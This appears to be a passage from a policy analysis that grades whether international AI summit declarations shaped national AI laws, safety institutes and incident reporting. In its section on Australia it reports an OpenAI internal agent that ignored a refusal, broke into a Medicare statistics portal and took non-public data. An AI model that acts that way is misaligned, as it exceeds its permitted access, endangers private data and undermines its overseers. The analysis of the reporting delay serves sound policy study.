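At Seoul, ministers also recognised their "role to establish frameworks" for managing the risks of frontier models at home. Several governments now have such frameworks. Statutes seldom cite political declarations, so a missing citation is weak evidence that the declaration had no influence. The dates of the first official steps towards each framework are more useful.

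| Place | Measure | First official step | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Draft rules of April 2023 | Unrelated |
| EU | AI Act, in force since August 2024 | Proposal of April 2021 | Unrelated |
| United States | Executive order, October 2023; revoked January 2025 | Preparations in mid-2023 | Plausibly helped |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, passed December 2024 | Bills from 2020 onwards | Plausibly helped, on safety duties only |
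| Japan | AI Promotion Act, passed May 2025 | Expert group of 2024 | Plausibly helped, mainly by the Hiroshima process |
| Britain | No frontier AI act | Election promise of June 2024 | Nothing to grade |

China's Interim Measures took effect three months before the Bletchley Declaration. Zhang and colleagues describe three later steps. In February 2025, an emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The Politburo held a session on early warning that April, and a guide to AI incidents followed in September. These steps can be explained without the declaration, because they fit into an emergency system that China has been building since the early 2000s, and the guide takes its ten types of incident from an existing Chinese standard.

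The safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 seem to follow the example of similar ones that companies signed in Seoul seven months earlier. China's government had joined neither of the government texts from Seoul, although its officials attended the ministerial session, as MLex reported.

The European Parliament added general-purpose AI to the draft EU AI Act in June 2023, but negotiators settled the rules for the most capable models only in December, so the Bletchley summit could still have influenced them. However, the summit did not unite its signatories behind binding rules. Less than three weeks later, France, Germany and Italy, which had all signed the declaration, proposed replacing binding duties for such models with codes of conduct, but the final Act kept the duties.

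Joe Biden signed the American executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit opened, and a White House fact sheet said it supported the summit, among other initiatives. The order required developers to report the largest training runs and their safety tests. An order of that size takes months to draft, so the summit probably influenced its date more than its contents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) stated in September 2024 that frontier AI regulation was now government policy in the United States, China, the EU and Britain. Four months later, Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

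South Korea's parliament passed an AI act in December 2024, after legislators had debated AI bills for about four years and less than two weeks after parliament impeached the president who had co-hosted the Seoul summit. The act requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks and to prepare for safety incidents. The summit may have shaped these duties, since they resemble what companies had promised in Seoul, but the act as a whole has older, mostly economic origins.

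Japan's law requires the government to write guidelines in keeping with international norms. This is an unusually direct link between a statute and voluntary texts, but Japanese officials usually mean the norms of the Hiroshima process, which Japan led in the G7.

Britain hosted the first summit and still has no frontier AI law. Before Bletchley, Sunak said that the answer was "not to rush to regulate", and the Labour politician Peter Kyle called him an "inaction man". Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Kyle became technology secretary and began to say that a government needs humility when companies outspend it on innovation. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing foreign investment. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill.

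California and New York, which can't sign international declarations, went further in 2025 by passing laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. California's law also defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This sets a threshold for harm without specifying which capabilities are too dangerous, but it is more exact than anything the Seoul governments have agreed on.

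The laws' likely connection to the summits is through the commitments that companies signed at Seoul, not through the governments' own texts. A few companies had written safety frameworks by early 2024, and at Seoul sixteen promised to have one. In 2025 the EU, through its code of practice, and California and New York, through their laws, all asked developers for such frameworks. Lawmakers could have copied the first companies directly, since Anthropic's framework predates the summits, but it was probably easier to legislate for something that most large developers had already promised in public.

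### Seven years of the OECD principles

The AI Principles that OECD members adopted in May 2019 have the longest record of any international AI text of this kind. They consist of five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments, on subjects such as research funding and skills. G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. OECD staff reported on implementation in 2021 and 2023, when their policy database held more than 900 initiatives from about 70 jurisdictions.

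The reports catalogue initiatives well but are poor evidence that the principles had any effect. National officials supply much of the information, and an initiative can count if it fits one of the principles, whatever the reason for it. Canada, China, Finland, France, Germany and Japan all had AI strategies before May 2019, when the principles were adopted. The principles are so broad that almost any later strategy would also match several of them. Most of the 900 entries therefore belong under "unrelated" or, on a generous reading, "plausibly helped".

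The definition of an AI system is much better evidence of influence. The EU's AI Act uses words very close to the OECD's, and its preamble states that the definition should match the work of international organisations. Two groups of lawyers are unlikely to have written such similar long sentences independently. The influence ran both ways, because the OECD revised its wording in November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its law, partly so that the two would agree. Even so, the binding law would be worded differently without the voluntary text, so the grade is "caused".

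The summit declarations have produced no shared definition of this kind. The nearest equivalent is the Paris signatories' wish to "align on incident classification". The OECD's experience suggests that such dull technical work can outlast the rest of a declaration.

### Ninety-two days in Australia

The 2026 declarations promise or request faster sharing of information about serious incidents. An Australian case shows what signatories would have to change. It began before either declaration existed, so nobody broke a promise under them, but it is unusually well documented and can serve as a baseline.

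OpenAI had assigned research on medical spending to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the following weeks from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request.

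| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in, 19 June | OpenAI's internal record, by 12 August | At most 54 |
| OpenAI's internal record | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | At least 29 |
| Email | Prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute informed, 19 September | 9 |

The whole chain took 92 days. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and objected to its reporting the break-in through a public mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary committee that the company had wanted to understand the facts first but should have informed those affected much sooner. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported.

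A duty to report would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of its internal record of the incident, the email would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before it came. The requirement would not have shortened the 54 days before that record, when OpenAI had apparently not yet identified the incident. To shorten that period, a regulator would also have to require developers to monitor their agents.

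Existing laws abroad probably would not have covered the case either. California's 24-hour reporting rule applies to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches, but Australian officials rated this incident "low" in impact. An agent that ignores a refusal and breaks into a government server may cause little damage, but the incident may still be an important warning. The Paris Declaration's term "precursor signals" seems to describe this kind of event.

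The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, found the email after almost 36 hours, confirmed the weakness on the fifth day and took the portal offline that evening. They also told the country's signals intelligence agency. Nobody told the AI Safety Institute until a ministerial adviser asked whether the agency had involved it and suggested doing so "as we will get asked when they were advised".

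Australia would have scored well on structural indicators in June 2026 because it had a safety institute, a cyber coordinator and an intelligence agency that handles attacks. But it had no working procedure that connected them. On this evidence, having a safety institute is a weak reason to expect timely reporting, in Australia or elsewhere.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up a taskforce within days of making the case public. The government is now considering requiring reports of AI-related cyber incidents and plans an AI safety law for 2027. It had consulted on mandatory rules for high-risk AI in September 2024, four months after the Seoul declaration, but decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing law. It dropped those plans despite having signed the declaration, then returned to the idea of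 mandatory rules within weeks of the incident.

### Since the Call for Control

Albanese's office learned of the Medicare case on 19 September, two days before the Call for Control appeared with his name on it, but there is no evidence that one led to the other. Recent AI incidents explain the Call better than the earlier declarations do. The Call refers to recent break-ins by AI systems, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from the months before. Finland and Norway, which launched the Call, had signed neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul texts.

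The Call's most visible result so far is another declaration. The Paris signatories named the Call in their preamble, according to the copy from the Government of the Netherlands, and addressed its request for shared incident reporting in more detail than the Call had. The Call plausibly contributed to the declaration, although Emmanuel Macron might well have held his meeting without it.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports the Call's largest request, that UN members explore a new institution. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported that, on the day the Call appeared, he also welcomed the first brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel must have written that brief beforehand, so it should not count as a response to the Call.

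Some domestic and bilateral steps are consistent with the declarations but are not clear evidence that governments implemented them. Britain and Canada agreed in October to use intelligence channels for sensitive reports on AI, which is close to what the Call asks for, but Britain had not signed it. According to Libnanews, Andy Burnham's message at the Paris meeting already included his plan to put AI at the centre of the British G20 presidency, so the declaration can't have caused it. Australia's planned law is a response to the Medicare case.

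The Dutch government published the text of the Paris Declaration without naming a ministry, a budget or a measure to carry it out. A government can name a contact point within a few weeks, although a law takes longer.

In November 2025, a year before the signing, the European Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act, so the baseline for the whistleblower promise includes that channel. Finland, France and the Netherlands could point to it without having done anything new. A channel for frontier AI in Canada or Bahrain would be much better evidence that the declaration had an effect.

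### How much the summits explain

The AI safety institutes are the best evidence that the summits mattered. No government had one before the Bletchley summit. Fifteen months later, eight of the eleven parties to the Seoul Declaration did, and most of these institutes had similar names and did similar work, testing models with the developers' consent. The summits also seem to have served as deadlines. The United States announced its institute during the Bletchley summit, Singapore announced its own during the Seoul summit, and France created INESIA ten days before it hosted the Paris summit.

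The summits probably helped the British model of an institute to spread. The obvious alternative explanation is ChatGPT, which alarmed all these governments at about the same time and might have led them to build something without any summits. But their laws differed widely after that shock. The EU adopted binding rules, Japan passed an act without penalties, and Britain passed none. Their institutes were much more alike, and governments that respond separately to the same shock don't usually create near-copies of one another's offices. This is evidence for the influence of the meetings more than the texts, and officials might have copied a successful British institute anyway.

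China complicates the comparison because it did not join the Seoul Declaration, yet in February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Belfield had already interpreted a 2024 party document as a commitment to found one. The dates fit two explanations: either signing made no difference, or the summits influenced a country that had refused to sign.

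The argument that the summits had little effect is strongest for legislation. China and the EU were following plans made before Bletchley. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI after the 2024 election. Canada signed at Bletchley and Seoul, but its 2022 AI bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Australia did more in the few weeks after an incident than its signature had led it to do in two years. California, which signed none of the declarations, places stronger binding duties on frontier developers than Britain, which started the summits.

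Elections, incidents and older plans explain the laws better than they explain the institutes. In the United States, for example, a change of president ended the executive order but left the testing body in place, under a new name and with a small budget.
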